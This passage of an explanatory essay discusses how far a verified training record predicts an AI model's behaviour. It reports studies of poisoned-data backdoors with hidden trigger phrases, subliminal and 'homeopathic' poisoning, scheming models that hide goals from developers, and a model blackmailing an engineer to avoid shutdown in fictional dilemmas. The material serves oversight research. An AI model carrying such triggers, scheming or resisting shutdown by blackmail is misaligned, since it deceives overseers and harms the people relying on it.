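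Changes of plan would be another problem. The Apertus team dropped a failed first attempt, cut one run short and had to regenerate deleted data. If each change had required a new licence, the chips might have stood idle while the authority decided. For reinforcement learning, the authority could approve the tasks and the programs that mark the model's attempts in advance, but not the attempts themselves, which the model makes during training.

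A more practical licence might cover only part of the plan. It could fix the maximum computation, the permitted datasets and the seed for the initial weights, and let the developer adjust the learning rate and data mixture without asking permission. Many models could satisfy such a licence, so the developer would still need a transcript to show which run produced the model it released.

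## What a verified training history says about a model's behaviour

Suppose a Prover discloses everything and the transcript passes every check, meaning that the recorded training produces the model, no rival record does, and nothing is missing from the transcript. The Verifier then knows as much about the run as the people who carried it out.

A verified training history settles claims about the training process. The Verifier can add up the computation, search the data for a banned text, and confirm that the developer carried out the safety training it promised. Claims about behaviour are harder to settle. In principle the history determines the model's behaviour too, because the data and settings fix the weights, and the weights fix how the model responds to any input. But nobody knows how to work out the responses from the data without building the model and testing it, and a tester can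 try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

| What the history settles | What people may want to conclude | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The run stayed below a limit on computation | The model lacks dangerous abilities | Better data or algorithms can make up for less computation |
| The data contained none of the banned papers | The model cannot help with that work | It may piece the answer together from permitted material |
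| The developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests | The model will refuse them | An unusual prompt may get around the training |
| Nobody tampered with the weights | The model has no hidden triggers | Ordinary training on the wrong documents can create one |

Developers already have the full records of their own training runs, so they are in the Verifier's position. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company offers only a hypothesis about which training changes led to a later improvement.

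### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents it takes to give a model a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents trained the model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

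Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors.

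A complete transcript would include the poisoned documents, but the Verifier still has to notice them. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest models trained on about 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. A program could read them all and easily spot gibberish, but a subtler attack might use documents that look ordinary. The developer may not know about the poisoned documents either, because anyone can put a page on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it. An honest developer could therefore hand over a true and complete history of a model with a backdoor.

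Writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, secretly favouring one company, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. The experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough for more complex behaviours or larger models.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Some training data have effects that no reader could guess from their content. Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

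Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In the open models they tested, it depended on the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. After training under a prompt that named ChatGPT, one student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in at most 1 per cent under Qwen's usual prompt. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models.

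An inspector who read the number lists would find nothing wrong with them. The training history is more useful because it shows which model, the teacher, generated the lists and whether the student started from the same weights as the teacher. The Verifier can then ask for the teacher's instructions and training record.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Checking each dataset separately can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned data that have little or no effect until someone adds clean data of the same kind. In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time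 if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

The table shows this and three other experiments. All the percentages are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned data and trigger | Clean data | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to answer in German, for "Michael" | Ordinary lists for other users | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
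| Bird names that have fallen out of use since 1838, for "Michael" | Bird names still in use, for other users | Talking like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on a task, under a prompt that asks for it | Normal answers under a normal prompt | Broader misconduct | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch, all labelled 7 | Correctly labelled digits without the patch | Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

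More training does not explain the results. Training on the German lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using twenty times as many lists produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. In the cheating experiment, the researchers kept the total at 970 examples, so the model that misbehaved more had seen only a fifth as many bad examples as the other.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task always appears with the name Michael, so the model can link German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name distinguishes the two kinds of list. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect.

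A regulator who approves datasets one by one could approve two that together create a backdoor. Testing a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it would also be misleading if the test left out the rest of the mixture. The Verifier needs to know everything the model trained on, which a complete history provides but most partial plans do not.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

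### Knowing where to look

Reading the training data is still a better way to predict a model's behaviour than guessing. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Forecasters saw a description of the model and some or all of the data, and predicted whether the training would make a given fault noticeably more common.

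Leading AI models were poor at forecasting whether training would cause a given fault. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8 per cent right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0 per cent. A purpose-built system got 69.7 per cent. It used one model to search the data for patterns that could cause faults, then combined the resulting ratings with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and the researchers measured faults with multiple-choice questions, so forecasts for a full training run could be less accurate.

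A forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time isn't reliable enough to clear a model, but evaluators can use it to decide what to test first. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example of why the choice of tests matters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The resulting model almost never misbehaved in the standard tests, but with a system prompt about coding, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight test questions were still harmful. An evaluator who knew about the flawed code would have a reason to try such a prompt.

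The history can also give evaluators a reason to examine the model's internal activity. In experiments described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models started to misbehave in tests when somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent of their fine-tuning data was bad. A pattern of internal activity associated with a misaligned character was already present at 5 per cent, when the tests still showed no misbehaviour. Evaluators should examine the pretraining data too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behaviour, and that post-training weakens this influence without removing it.

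### Testing earlier checkpoints

Testing checkpoints from the middle of training may reveal things that testing the finished model does not. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the case for such tests. Apollo tests AI models for deception and plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. Apollo argues that testers will miss a scheming model only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and they cannot understand its reasoning. A finished model might meet both conditions. An earlier checkpoint might have the same goals but hide them less well, or reason about them in plain words that later training removed.

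Evaluators can then use the training data to judge how serious a warning sign is. If a checkpoint pretends to share its developers' aims during a test, they can check its recorded attempts at real training tasks to see whether it did the same there and was rewarded for it. They can also look for the cause, since a single faulty dataset is easier to fix than a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks.

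Apollo would also like a record of the developer's decisions, which an ordinary transcript lacks. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to hide such reasoning. The transcript would contain the added examples but not the reason for adding them.

These methods are mostly untested. Apollo notes that nobody has yet found a scheming model of this kind outside experiments, so evaluators don't know what the early signs look like, and a model might start scheming without any of its checkpoints showing signs of it. It is also unclear how many corrections of this sort are too many.

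### Training again without the suspect data

If evaluators suspect that certain data caused a problem, a complete history lets them test this by repeating the training without that data, keeping everything else unchanged, and comparing the two models. They can start from the last checkpoint before the data appeared, so checking a fine-tuning dataset may take very little compute. If the suspect documents are scattered through the pretraining data, however, evaluators have to repeat almost the whole run.

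To test a document's effect by retraining the model without it, the Verifier has to keep the original seed. Under Choi and colleagues' seed rule, removing even one document would change the seed, so the Verifier would have to suspend the rule for this experiment. Even with the same seed, the effect of a small change in the data grows as training goes on, and the two models may differ in ways unrelated to what the document said. To separate those differences from the effect of the document's content, the Verifier could train both versions with several seeds, which would take several times as much compute.

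Retraining also works only if the Verifier knows what to measure. A model trained without the 250 poisoned documents would lack the backdoor, but a Verifier who didn't know the trigger phrase would probably see no difference.

#### Predicting the result

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes a way to predict the outcome of such experiments without retraining each time. Every training example i gets a number wᵢ, which is 0 if the model trains on it normally and 1 if the model ignores it. Leaving out the learning rate, a training step on one example becomes

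θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − (1 − wᵢ) · gᵢ

where θ stands for the weights and gᵢ for the gradient. Let f(w) be whatever the Verifier wants to measure in the finished model, such as the probability that it writes a particular sentence. The original run gives f when every w is 0. The Verifier wants f when w is 1 for the deleted examples and 0 for the rest.

Gunn approaches this like someone who estimates the height of a nearby point on a hill from the height, slope and curvature where they stand. In mathematics this is a Taylor series:

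f(w) = f(0) + slope terms + curvature terms + higher terms

With n training examples there are n slopes and about n² curvatures, far too many to store. Gunn's method runs the training calculation many times, each time tracking how the final weights would respond if all the w's changed together in one random combination. The stored responses are enough to estimate the effect of deleting any small set of examples, even if nobody decided in advance what to delete or measure. For example, an artist could ask how likely a model would have been to produce a certain image without training on the artist's work.

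The estimate relies on what Gunn calls stability, the assumption that later terms in the series shrink very quickly. This holds if small changes in the data have only limited effects on what is being measured. Backdoors may be a difficult case, since in Souly and colleagues' experiments the trigger worked with 250 documents but not with 100. The error bound also grows with the number of deleted examples.

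The cost is high. The proof requires a number of repetitions equal to

k = 16m / ε², with m = 8 · ln(2s / δ)

where ε is the error, in units that depend on how stable the measurement is, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and s is the number of terms after f(0). For an error of 0.1, a 5 per cent chance of failure and three terms, k is about 61,000. Each repetition takes more work than ordinary training. Developers might accept this for a small model but not for one that costs $100 million to train.

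Fewer repetitions may be enough in practice. Gunn used 500 to test the method on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. He deleted the 18 names that contain the letter x and predicted how well the model would then handle the name "max". Including curvature and the next term gave better predictions than slopes alone. Gunn calls these experiments "extremely minimal" and did not study how stability changes with model or dataset size. The method keeps the original run's random choices fixed, so it needs the seeds and the order of the data as well as the data.

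### Training choices with known effects

A training history would be better evidence of a model's behaviour if developers knew what particular kinds of training do. Anthropic has some evidence on this from its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

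The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling this data lowered it to about 1 per cent. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice achieved the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader set of automated tests.

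Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and reports improvements. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. A Verifier who finds this kind of training in a transcript therefore has some reason to expect better behaviour.

But the details of the training data matter. Anthropic produced the advice conversations in several stages, the last of which had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its written principles more closely. Anthropic trained models on the conversations with and without that last stage, and found that the model misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time with it and 19 per cent without it. Both versions would fit the description "conversations in which an AI gives ethical advice", and an inspector who read samples of each might not guess how different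 the results would be.

The history can also show when a good test score means less than it seems to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never chose blackmail. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Someone who saw only the blackmail scores could easily have thought the two models were equally safe.

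Kutasov and colleagues mostly studied Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their fictional dilemmas, but they say they cannot rule out that it would take harmful action in other situations.
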